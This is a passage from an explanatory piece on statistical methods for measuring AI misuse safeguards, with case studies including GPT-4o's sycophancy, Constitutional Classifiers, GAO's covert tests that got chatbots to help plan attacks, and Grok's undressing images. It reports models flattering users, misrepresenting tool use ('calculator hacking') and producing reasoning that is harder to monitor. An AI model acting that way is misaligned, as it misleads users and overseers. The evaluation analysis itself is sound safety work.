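Comparing the first month with the fourth would not show whether the safeguard had weakened, because the traffic might have changed. If the holdout's rate rose from 20 to 36 over the same period, a rate of 18 in the launched group would mean the safeguard was still halving misuse.

A holdout can be smaller than an arm of an ordinary A/B test. When nearly everyone has the new version, that group has almost no sampling error, so about 157,000 accounts on the old version, under 1% of a product with 20 million accounts, are enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10 per 100,000. Detecting a lasting effect of 2 per 100,000 would take a holdout of about 3.9 million accounts.

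A provider can also withhold all of a season's safeguard changes from one group of accounts, called a holdout, to measure their combined effect. Adding up the effects from separate tests would not reliably give this total, because two classifiers may stop the same requests. The holdout must keep taking in a random share of new accounts, or it will gradually become a sample of long-standing customers. It also leaves some people without protections that the provider believes in, an ethical problem that grows with time.

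### When the A/B test measures the wrong thing

A randomised test can give a reassuring result about a harmful change, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update was not a safeguard, but a randomised test of one could fail in the same way.

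Before launch, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, ran safety evaluations and had expert staff try it. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

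The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test may well have estimated user approval correctly, since people did like the new version. But people tend to like flattery, so the harm itself could raise the score. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned to please people. A provider makes a similar mistake when it measures misuse with the same classifier it uses to block misuse. Including more users would only have made the estimate of approval more precise.

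An A/B test that measured sycophancy directly might not have needed many users. If the share of replies that a reviewer would call sycophantic had doubled from 5% to 10%, grading about 430 replies per arm, each from a different user, would have detected the change with 80% power. But somebody would have had to think of measuring it, which is why the testers' vague unease was valuable. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

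It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early. Volunteers may well spot problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are not a random sample, so other users may encounter problems at a different rate.

For a safeguard, approval ratings would probably mislead in the opposite direction, because few people give a thumbs-up to a refusal, even a correct one. A provider that judged a classifier by ratings and usage could remove one that worked.

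### Shadow running

Shadow running lets a provider evaluate a classifier before its scores trigger any action. Two classifiers can score the same messages, so differences between groups of users do not affect the comparison. The provider can also measure how much computing power the classifier will need and check whether its flag rate is tolerable.

Anthropic ran the newer version of its Constitutional Classifiers in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The classifiers screen for requests and answers that could help someone make weapons capable of mass casualties. A first stage that uses little compute passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that uses more, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%.

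The 0.38% and 0.05% figures are not comparable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports the 0.38% from a random sample of 5,000 conversations by free and paying users of Claude.ai. It is the increase in the refusal rate, equal to 19 conversations, when researchers added classifiers to a model that already refused some requests. Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the newer system flagged. One conversation can contain many queries, so if a system flags one query in each of a few conversations, its rate per query will be lower than its rate per conversation.

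The scope of the classifiers also matters. The 0.38% came from a version that covered only chemical weapons. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. An earlier prototype, tuned to be as hard to defeat as possible, refused about 44% of that traffic. Estimates like these help rule out versions that would refuse too often to be usable.

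A better baseline for the newer system is Anthropic's rebuild of the earlier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The newer system refused 0.05%, a reduction of about 32%. Two intermediate versions refused less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but were easier to defeat in Anthropic's tests. These rates may come from different periods and models. Scoring the same stored conversations with all four systems would remove those differences.

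Anthropic's announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the technical paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged, so the figure includes any real misuse the system caught.

Shadow running cannot measure how people respond to a block, because nothing is blocked. If someone sends four harmful requests during shadow running, the classifier might flag all four. Once blocking begins, the same person might give up after the first request, producing one flag, or try ten more wordings, producing between one and eleven. A chemist whose legitimate request is blocked might complain, rephrase or leave. The flag rate in shadow running could therefore be higher or lower than the rate after launch, and the number of requests that would have been blocked does not measure how many harmful acts blocking would prevent.

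Combining shadow running with an A/B test fills much of this gap. The provider runs the new classifier in both arms but lets it block requests in only one, then follows each account from the first time the classifier flags it. Both groups are treated the same until then, so the flagged accounts should be alike on average, and any difference in what they do afterwards shows the effect of the block. If blocking cut the share of flagged accounts that sent another harmful request in the following month from 20% to 10%, about 200 flagged accounts per arm would be enough to detect it. The design measures the effect only on people the classifier catches, so it misses anyone who is deterred from trying because the classifier exists and anyone skilled enough to avoid a flag.

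None of Anthropic's deployment figures for these classifiers comes from such a test. The figures are useful evidence of how often the classifiers would interrupt people, but they don't show how much misuse the interruptions prevent.

### Replaying old prompts on a new version

Shadow running suits a classifier that runs alongside the model. When the model changes, for example because the developer has trained it to refuse more, the provider can replay old prompts instead. It takes a stored conversation up to and including one of the user's messages and generates a reply with the new version. Both versions receive the same prompt, so a difference between their replies should come from the new version or from chance.

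Williams and colleagues tested how well this predicts behaviour after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they froze their forecasts before looking at the live results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the rates predicted by replay had a median error of a factor of 1.5. It also compares replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was closer than a simple guess of no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, partly because many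 of the rates had barely moved.

The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live traffic. This kept the model and prompts the same, so any large gap between the replayed and live rates had to come from the replay set-up. Differences in the set-up explained most of the biggest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Before replaying prompts on a new safeguard, a provider should run this check on the version it already uses.

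The data also leave out some of the people a safeguard is meant to stop. OpenAI used conversations only from users who allowed the company to train on their data, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from outside developers. Someone planning a crime may be more likely than others to choose a temporary chat. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The worked example's rate of 20 cases per 100,000 is above that threshold, but the most serious misuse is probably below it.

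Replay needs a grader that works equally well on both versions. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks on GPT-6 Astra, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model triggered about half as many high-severity flags for misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes shorter, more compressed reasoning, which gives monitors less information. If the graders relied on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from missed cases.

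### The GAO test and the user's next move

A replay in 2026 dealt directly with misuse. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, had covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, concludes that the investigators obtained largely viable attack plans. All four platforms showed some resistance, but each gave the investigators usable information in under 12 hours.

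In a written response included in the GAO report, OpenAI said it had taken the requests that produced 325 of the responses and replayed them on GPT-6 Astra. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged three of the original responses to have fallen short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind all three.

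These are realistic prompts from people trying hard to get past the safeguards, so they are a more demanding test than ordinary traffic. But the result for the three failures is weak evidence of improvement, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next and OpenAI picked these three prompts because the old model had answered them badly. Suppose the old model had a 1% chance of failing on each of the 325 prompts. It would fail about three times, and if OpenAI reran the unchanged model on those three prompts, it would pass all of them 97% of the time. Running both the old model and Astra several times on each prompt would show how much of the improvement was real. The broader shift towards refusals across all 325 is better evidence, because the old model's failures did not determine which prompts were included.

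Even a real improvement on those prompts would not show that the investigators would have failed against Astra. They chose each message after seeing the reply to the last one, but replay keeps the old messages. When Astra refuses one, the next message in the log responds to an answer that Astra never gave. The investigators would have sent a different message after the refusal, and its content is unknown.

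The failure rate per prompt in a replay doesn't show how often persistent users succeed. Kevin Walsh of GAO said one of the companies had classified the outcomes of more than 300 of the agency's prompts as roughly one-third harmless answers, one-third refusals, and one-third redirections to something less harmful. The investigators still got what they were after. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a new model halved the chance per attempt, a replay would show half as many failures, but that person would still have a 78% chance of succeeding.

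Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a single reply may miss how users and models adapt to each other. In early experiments, they found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns. This is reassuring for ordinary conversations, but their data provide little evidence about people trying to defeat a refusal.

A provider could measure persistence by hiring testers, randomly assigning each to the old or new version, and recording how many succeed within 12 hours. GAO instead randomly assigned two platforms to each of two attack scenarios. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the agency agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms. The hundreds of prompts do not solve this problem, because GAO assigned whole platforms, and there were only four.

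Anthropic also objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so the test could not show how much the models had added to what investigators could find elsewhere. A third group of testers with only a search engine would supply that comparison. Even then, the results would come from paid testers with a fixed deadline, and real misusers may give up sooner or keep going much longer.

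## Before-and-after comparisons around a change of policy or classifier

Providers often apply a new safeguard to every user on the same day, especially in an emergency. That leaves no untreated users, so an analyst has to compare the periods before and after the change. The simplest estimate is the average outcome after the change minus the average outcome before it. This difference equals the safeguard's effect only if the outcome would have stayed the same without the safeguard, but misuse rates usually change over time.

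Suppose a provider measures misuse every week with a classifier that never changes. The rate starts at 32 cases per 100,000 conversations and falls by 0.5 a week, perhaps because a popular jailbreak is going out of date. After 24 weeks the provider introduces a new safeguard, and misuse averages 13.6 cases per 100,000 over the next 12 weeks. If the earlier decline had continued without the safeguard, the average for those 12 weeks would have been about 17.2, so the safeguard accounts for a drop of about 3.6, or 21%. Comparing 13.6 with the average of about 26 over the 24 weeks before the change would suggest that the safeguard nearly halved misuse, because that comparison also counts the decline that was already under way.

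### Projecting the earlier trend

An interrupted time series makes this correction by fitting a line to the weeks before the change and extending it past the change. The standard model is:

Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·(time since change)·after + error

Y is the outcome in a given week, time counts weeks from the start of the data, and "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The starting level b0 and the weekly trend b1 predict what would have happened without the safeguard. The level term b2 is the jump at the change, and the slope term b3 is the difference between the new weekly trend and the old one.

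In the example, b0 is 32 and b1 is −0.5, so the old trend predicts a rate of 20 in the first week of the new safeguard. Suppose the actual rate that week is 15 and then falls by only 0.25 a week. The level term, b2, is then −5 and the slope term, b3, is +0.25. The effect k weeks after the change is b2 + b3·k, so it shrinks from −5 at the start to −2 after 12 weeks, and would reach zero after 20 weeks if both trends continued. An analyst who reported only the initial jump would miss this decline. Some safeguards should mainly affect the slope, such as a team that reduces misuse gradually by working through a backlog of abusive accounts.

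Measurements from neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, which statisticians call autocorrelation. For example, a jailbreak that raises misuse one week will probably still be circulating the next. Ordinary regression assumes that errors in different weeks are independent, so its confidence intervals are too narrow. If errors in successive weeks have a correlation of 0.5, 24 weeks contain about as much information about an average as eight independent weeks would. A test designed to have a 5% false positive rate would then have a rate of about 26%. Analysts can model the correlation directly or use standard errors that allow for it, but both methods need a fairly long series.

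Two points on each side of the change are enough to draw the lines but not to estimate the noise. A common rule of thumb is to have at least eight points on each side, which is still not many. Even with no autocorrelation, a trend fitted to eight weeks predicts the rate 12 weeks after the change with a standard error of about 2.6 times the noise in a single week. With 24 weeks of history, the standard error is about 0.75 times that noise. On a product with a million conversations a week and 20 cases per 100,000, chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of about 1.4 per 100,000. Eight weeks of history would therefore give a standard error of about 3.6, too large to reliably detect the effect of −2 that remains at week 12. Daily data give more points, but each day has fewer cases and is more strongly correlated with the days around it.

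Analysts can check the model with placebo dates. They pretend that the safeguard began on an earlier date, fit the model using only data from before the real change, and repeat this for every date with enough weeks of data on either side. If a fifth of these false dates produce a jump as large as the real one, the real jump is not unusual. A jump that passes this test is unusual, but something else that happened in the same week could still have caused it.

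### What else could have moved the numbers

The most obvious alternative cause of a break in the data is another change made at the same time. If a provider responds to a scandal by introducing a new classifier, a paywall and a round of bans in one week, its data will show a single break, and no statistical model can separate the effects of the three measures. A change in how the provider counts misuse can also produce a break.

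Regression to the mean can also make a change look effective, because providers tend to act when misuse is at its worst, and a more ordinary week usually follows an unusually bad one. Suppose weekly misuse varies randomly around 20 cases per 100,000 with a standard deviation of 4, and the provider tightens its classifier after any week above 28. Those weeks average about 29.5. The next week would average 20 even if the provider did nothing, so a useless change would appear to cut misuse by about a third.

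Fitting a trend can make this problem worse. If misuse climbed for several weeks before the provider reacted, the fitted line keeps climbing after the change, and the gap between the line and the actual rate widens every week. The analyst can leave out the weeks that prompted the decision, or look at how quickly earlier peaks subsided when nobody intervened.

Users and providers may react to a change before its official date. Users who hear that a capability is about to disappear may rush to use it, which raises the "before" figure. A provider may also switch on a safeguard before announcing it, which lowers that figure. Laws tend to be announced long before they take effect. The EU's ban on AI nudification tools, which make people in photos appear undressed, took effect in early December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).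 A study of that ban should leave out the weeks just before it, when some providers may already have been complying.

Finally, the mix of users can change. If a restriction drives away casual users, the average outcome will change even if the remaining users behave as they did before. Following the same accounts before and after the restriction solves this problem for the users who stay, but it leaves out those who left.

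### Grok's restrictions in January 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on xAI's social network, X. Users can reply to somebody's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began using this feature to undress women, and some children, in photos. X restricted the feature twice in January, and the European non-profit AI Forensics sampled Grok's images before and after.

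The first sample, collected for Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), contains 20,000 images that Grok made for 8,500 users. A Google vision model classified 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar results. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. The image counts in the timeline below come from Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

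| Dates | Event | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| December 22–30 | | 311,762 images in nine days |
| December 25–January 1 | | First sample: 53% minimal attire |
| December 31 | Musk posts a Grok image of himself in a bikini | |
| December 31–January 8 | | Over 4.4 million images in nine days |
| January 8–9 | X limits image generation to paying users | |
| January 13 | The Telegraph reports that Grok is censoring such requests | |
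| January 13–14 | | Second sample: under 10% minimal attire |
| January 14 | X announces restrictions for all users | |

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's announcement that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. X had changed Grok's behaviour before this announcement, which seems to come too late to explain the second sample. The Verge found that the announced rules matched the changes The Telegraph had reported the day before. An analyst who used the announcement as the start date would have counted much of the treated period as "before".

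The paywall had already changed who was making the images. Verified (paying) users made 22% of them before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. This change could explain the whole fall in the share of images showing minimal attire only if that share had always been much lower among verified users. If it was 10% for them in December, it must have been about 65% for everyone else to give 53% overall, which seems unlikely. On January 9, with the paywall in place, Bouchaud told WIRED (*X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem*) that the prompts and results were of the same kind as before, only fewer. The later refusals are therefore the most plausible main cause of the fall in the share.

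The share of sexualised images is a poor guide to the amount of abuse. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts in early January contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, put the share of sexualised images of anyone at 65%. These two estimates and Bouchaud's use three different definitions, but all are around half, while the number of images per day rose 14-fold.

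The number of images of people in minimal attire on X's public feed probably fell by much more than their share did, because the paywall also significantly reduced the total number of images. Without that reduction, the number could have risen even as the share fell by four-fifths. A 53% share at the late-December rate of about 35,000 images a day is roughly 18,000 such images, while a 10% share at the early-January rate of about 490,000 a day would be 49,000.

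Some of that drop in volume would probably have happened anyway, since the surge took off after a post by Musk and fads tend to pass. Other events could also have discouraged users. Musk warned on January 3 that people who made illegal content would face consequences, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 10–11, and the UK media regulator opened an investigation on January 12. These events and the fading of the fad explain a fall in requests better than they explain a sharp fall in one type of image, although users may have switched to tamer edits as the publicity grew.

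Both samples covered only images that Grok's account posted on X. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the standalone app still made pictures for non-subscribers after the paywall. On January 14, reporters from The Verge used a free account in the app to generate revealing images of a person. Bouchaud said that Grok's own website could produce photorealistic nudity that Grok on X could not, according to Matthews (2026) in The Washington Times. Even on X, Grok largely did not fulfill requests for bikinis but still generated images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

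AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on January 19 and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais adds in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that Grok refused Euronews's own request for a sexual image the next day. The conversations show that people were still using the capability, but not whether they had moved there from X.

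The restrictions also did not remove images already in circulation. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

X could answer most of these questions from its own logs. Daily counts of requests, refusals and finished images for each account, from November to February, would let an analyst separate a fall in demand from a rise in refusals and follow people who were already paying in December. The counts would have to include the app and website. Outsiders could make a cruder comparison. Bouchaud had also collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, at least a quarter of which were requests for images, and a matching collection in mid-January would have shown whether people were still asking for them.

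### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. The baseline is the version of GPT-5 released on August 15, seven weeks earlier. Clinicians made a separate comparison with GPT-4o, an older model:

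| Signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | Fewer undesired replies in live traffic, compared with August GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm or suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

These reductions all measure changes in what the model wrote, not how users fared afterwards. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning the guides' particular criteria, which may not always match what helps a person in distress.

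Besides introducing the new model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Rerouting could affect the comparison by changing which conversations each model handles. For self-harm and suicide, OpenAI links the 65% reduction to the new model and additional safeguards together, so that figure cannot be the effect of the model alone.

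These conversations are so rare that OpenAI has to search for them automatically. If its detector became more sensitive between August and October, it would have picked up milder conversations that are easier to answer well. The failure rate would then have fallen even if the model had not changed.

The reductions are also relative. Falls from 10% to 3.5% and from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first prevents ten times as many bad replies. Without the August failure rate, a reader cannot tell how many bad replies the update prevented.

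Testing both versions of a model on the same prompts keeps changes in the mix of users from affecting the comparison. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 this way. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% on mental health and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so regression to the mean could account for part of the gain.

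The same addendum provides a rough placebo test. Unacceptable replies to prompts about sexual exploitation fell from 21.5% to 9%, although the October update was meant to help people in distress. The training may have carried over to other subjects, or the October version may have included other changes. If it did include other changes, they may also explain part of the improvement in replies to people in distress.

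The clinicians' ratings are the most independent evidence that the replies improved. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found reductions of 39–52%. These reductions are smaller than those in live traffic, but they neither confirm nor contradict the live figures, because the baseline model and the conversations were different. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. If their errors were equally common for both models, the errors probably made the improvement look smaller than it was.

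OpenAI could isolate the new model's effect by replaying a random sample of October conversations on the August version, then asking clinicians to rate both replies without knowing which model wrote each. To find out whether all the changes together helped users, it would need to measure something other than the model's replies, such as whether people contacted a crisis line. It would also need weekly figures for that outcome from well before August, and the date of each change.

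### Fewer biology fallbacks on Fable 5

Anthropic's August 2026 update made Fable 5's biology classifier more permissive, so the company's figure of about 85% fewer fallbacks measures a reduction in false alarms, not in misuse. If anything, a more permissive classifier will let more misuse through, unless it also gets better at recognising misuse.

Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company, then rewrote the classifier's constitution, a set of rules that separates permitted from blocked content. It used those rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and verified that it would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. That check matters as much as the 85% figure, and a full evaluation would report the share of harmful requests that the old and new versions each missed.

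The 85% figure comes from the company's testing and, like a flag rate from shadow running, does not capture how users respond. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks a day and the new one would cause 150 on the same requests. If people who had given up on biology questions came back and tripled the number of requests, the new classifier would cause 450 fallbacks a day. The live count would fall by only 55%, even though the classifier worked as it did in the test and users got far more help.

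The fallback model also changed. Before launch, Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article. By August it fell back to the newer Opus 5. A user whose question still triggered the classifier may therefore have received a better answer than in June, and a count of fallbacks would not measure any such improvement.

The same article gives two possible outside baselines. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Repeating these tests after the August update would give an independent before-and-after comparison on fixed questions. The improvement might be smaller than 85%, since technical benchmark questions are more likely than questions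 about lab results to fall in the areas that Anthropic still blocks.

An interrupted time series on live traffic would have little data from before the update, because the June suspension had limited public use of Fable 5 to about six weeks. Anthropic would need daily counts of biology requests and fallbacks from accounts active both before and after August 7. To make any claim about misuse, it would also need experts to review a random sample of the requests that the new classifier let through.

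Later changes to safeguards also make a long follow-up difficult. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new biology access programme and reports that the latest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of that reduction comes from a decision to let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, so the policy changed along with the classifier.

### Deepfake incidents around new policies

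In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how 22 laws, platform rules and other initiatives affected deepfakes, which are AI-made fakes of real people. They used monthly counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on media reports. They adjusted the counts for public attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake", and for access to the technology, measured by the popularity of eight software projects. They then compared the average adjusted risk in the three months before and after each initiative, correcting for the number of tests.

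Adjusted risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok's August 2020 policy update, with a corrected p-value of 0.002. Risk rose slightly after the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety by a group of governments, and after the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but neither rise was statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues conclude that measures can reduce risk when they reach a platform, but not when they fail to reach the anonymous people who make deepfakes.

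The TikTok result is weak evidence for this plausible idea. The test compares three monthly values with three others. The database recorded about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month up to June 2020 and about 0.3 a month over the following year or so. At those rates, a three-month window contains less than one incident on average. The adjusted measure uses the logarithm of the count, which is undefined at zero, so a month without incidents needs a substitute value. The estimated change may depend more on that value and on the model's expected count than on anything that happened on TikTok.

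The timing is also a problem because, in one analysis, an algorithm that searches for breaks in the data placed the start of the low-risk period in July 2020, before TikTok's update. Abraham and colleagues labelled that period "COVID-era suppression", which is a rival explanation for the fall. The database also includes deepfakes from outside TikTok, where TikTok's rules don't apply.

Another of the 22 events, a contest to build deepfake detectors that Facebook launched in December 2019, provides an accidental placebo date. Adjusted risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations after the launch, with a corrected p-value of 0.006. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest led people to discover more deepfakes. But a California law took effect on January 1 and Facebook's own deepfake ban followed on January 6, so the periods after the three events overlap almost entirely. The simplest explanation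 is that this series can move by almost two standard deviations for reasons unrelated to policy.

Abraham and colleagues attribute the rises in risk after two clusters of policies, in 2020 and 2022, to an existing upward trend. That is reasonable, but the same kind of trend could hide a beneficial effect of a later law. Comparing the averages before and after a policy does not account for the trend, whereas an interrupted time series would estimate it for each event. Abraham and colleagues caution that their comparisons show associations in time, but they use more causal language in their main conclusions.

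The same study includes a much more convincing before-and-after comparison. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision. Cruise reported six to eight collisions a month until it suspended operations in October 2023, after which the number dropped to nearly zero. The suspension almost certainly caused the drop, since cars that are off the road cannot collide. The incident database shows no such drop, so a policy could work without producing a visible change in that database.

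A causal claim about TikTok's policy would require similarly complete records from TikTok. The company could randomly sample videos from each week of 2019 to 2021, including those it later removed, and have reviewers label the deepfakes by one fixed standard. The weekly samples would provide enough data points to estimate the trend before the policy and test placebo dates. The pandemic would remain a problem because it changed what people posted in the same months. Separating its effect from the policy's would require data from a platform that did not change its rules.

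## Difference-in-differences across providers, models and groups of users

Difference-in-differences estimates a safeguard's effect by taking the change in misuse at the provider that introduced it and subtracting the change over the same period at a provider that did not. The comparison provider can help to show how misuse would have changed without the safeguard.

Suppose provider A switches on a new misuse classifier on June 1 while provider B changes nothing. Outside researchers measure misuse at both in the same way, in cases per 100,000 conversations:

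| | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Provider B | 18 | 17 | −1 |
| A minus B | 2 | −5 | −7 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −8 − (−1) = −7. If A's rate had fallen by 1, as B's did, it would have been 19 in June instead of 12. A before-and-after comparison of A would attribute the whole fall of 8 to the classifier. Comparing the two providers in June alone would give −5, because A's rate started 2 higher than B's.

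Writing Y(1) for misuse with the classifier and Y(0) for misuse without it, the estimate splits into two parts:

change at A − change at B = E[Y_June(1) − Y_June(0) | A] + (E[Y_June(0) − Y_May(0) | A] − E[Y_June(0) − Y_May(0) | B])

The first term on the right is the classifier's effect on A's users in June. The bracket is the gap between the changes that A and B would have seen if neither had a new classifier. Parallel trends is the assumption that this gap is zero. The assumption can hold even if A and B have different kinds of users. If A has always attracted more hackers, for example, that difference is present in both months and cancels out. But if a jailbreak that works only on A's model starts spreading in June, its effect remains in the bracket.

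The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or proportional terms. Suppose the control is provider C, where misuse fell from 4 to 2 cases per 100,000. If A's rate would also have fallen by 2 without the classifier, its expected rate is 18, and the classifier prevented 6 cases per 100,000. But if A's rate would have halved, as C's did, the expected rate is 10, and the classifier increased misuse. Two months of data are not enough to tell which is right. The choice hardly matters when provider B is the control, because B's rate started close to A's, so the proportional calculation gives a similar estimate of −6.9.

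### Probing parallel trends

Analysts usually start by looking at earlier periods. Suppose A's rate was 24 in March, 22 in April and 20 in May, while B's stayed at 18. A was already falling by 2 a month relative to B, so if that trend continued, the classifier caused only 5 of the 7. An event study extends this check by plotting the gap between the groups in every period, relative to the gap in a period just before the change.

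A placebo outcome is one that the safeguard should not affect but a confounder probably would. If A's new classifier covers only biology, the analyst can run the same calculation on requests for help with fraud. A similar relative fall in those requests would suggest that something else changed at A, such as a price rise or a wave of bans.

These checks cannot prove parallel trends, because the assumption concerns what would have happened at A in June without the classifier, which nobody observed. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) points out that parallel movement beforehand is neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold. Two providers can move together for a year and then diverge in June for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

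Pre-trend tests are also weak. With a million conversations a month at each provider, a comparison of April with May has a standard error of about 2.8 from sampling alone. It would detect A's relative drift of 2 only about 11% of the time, so passing the test is very weak evidence of parallel trends. *Back to Feedback* (2025) cites a case in which the data passed a pre-trend test but the difference-in-differences estimates were far from the result of an experiment.

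Adding a control does not remove regression to the mean either. If A's usual rate is 14, a short-lived jailbreak pushes it to 20 in May, and A responds with a classifier that has no effect, the rate will still return to 14 while B's stays flat. The estimate will then be −6. *Back to Feedback* notes that economists face the same problem when they study democratisation, which tends to follow a temporary dip in a country's GDP. Analysts can detect a spike like A's if they look at more than one earlier month.

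Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, propose a stricter way to use data from earlier periods. The analyst decides in advance how large a departure from parallel trends is tolerable. If the earlier data exceed that limit, the analyst reports no estimate of the effect. Otherwise, the analyst reports a confidence interval that widens with the size and uncertainty of the earlier departures. They applied this method to a reform that abolished some district councils in Vietnam. For two outcomes, the earlier departures were within the limit, and the confidence intervals included zero. For a third, whether there was an agricultural centre, Mikhaeil and Harshaw reported no estimate because the earlier trends diverged too much.

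This still assumes that departures from parallel trends are no worse after treatment than the tolerable ones before it. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a simpler method, which takes the change in the gap between the two groups at the time of treatment and ranks it among earlier changes in the same gap. With 11 earlier monthly changes, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 12, so the method needs a long history.

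Hidden differences between users can bias a difference-in-differences estimate when their influence on the outcome changes over time. Park, Lipkovich and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift*, give users' intent on a digital platform as an example. In a study of misuse, A's more skilled users might behave like everybody else until somebody publishes a jailbreak that only skilled users can carry out. Park and colleagues' method adjusts for such differences with proxy variables, such as users' earlier activity on unrelated features. The proxies must satisfy conditions that researchers cannot fully confirm from the data, so the method replaces one untestable assumption with others that may be more plausible.

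### Other AI providers as the control

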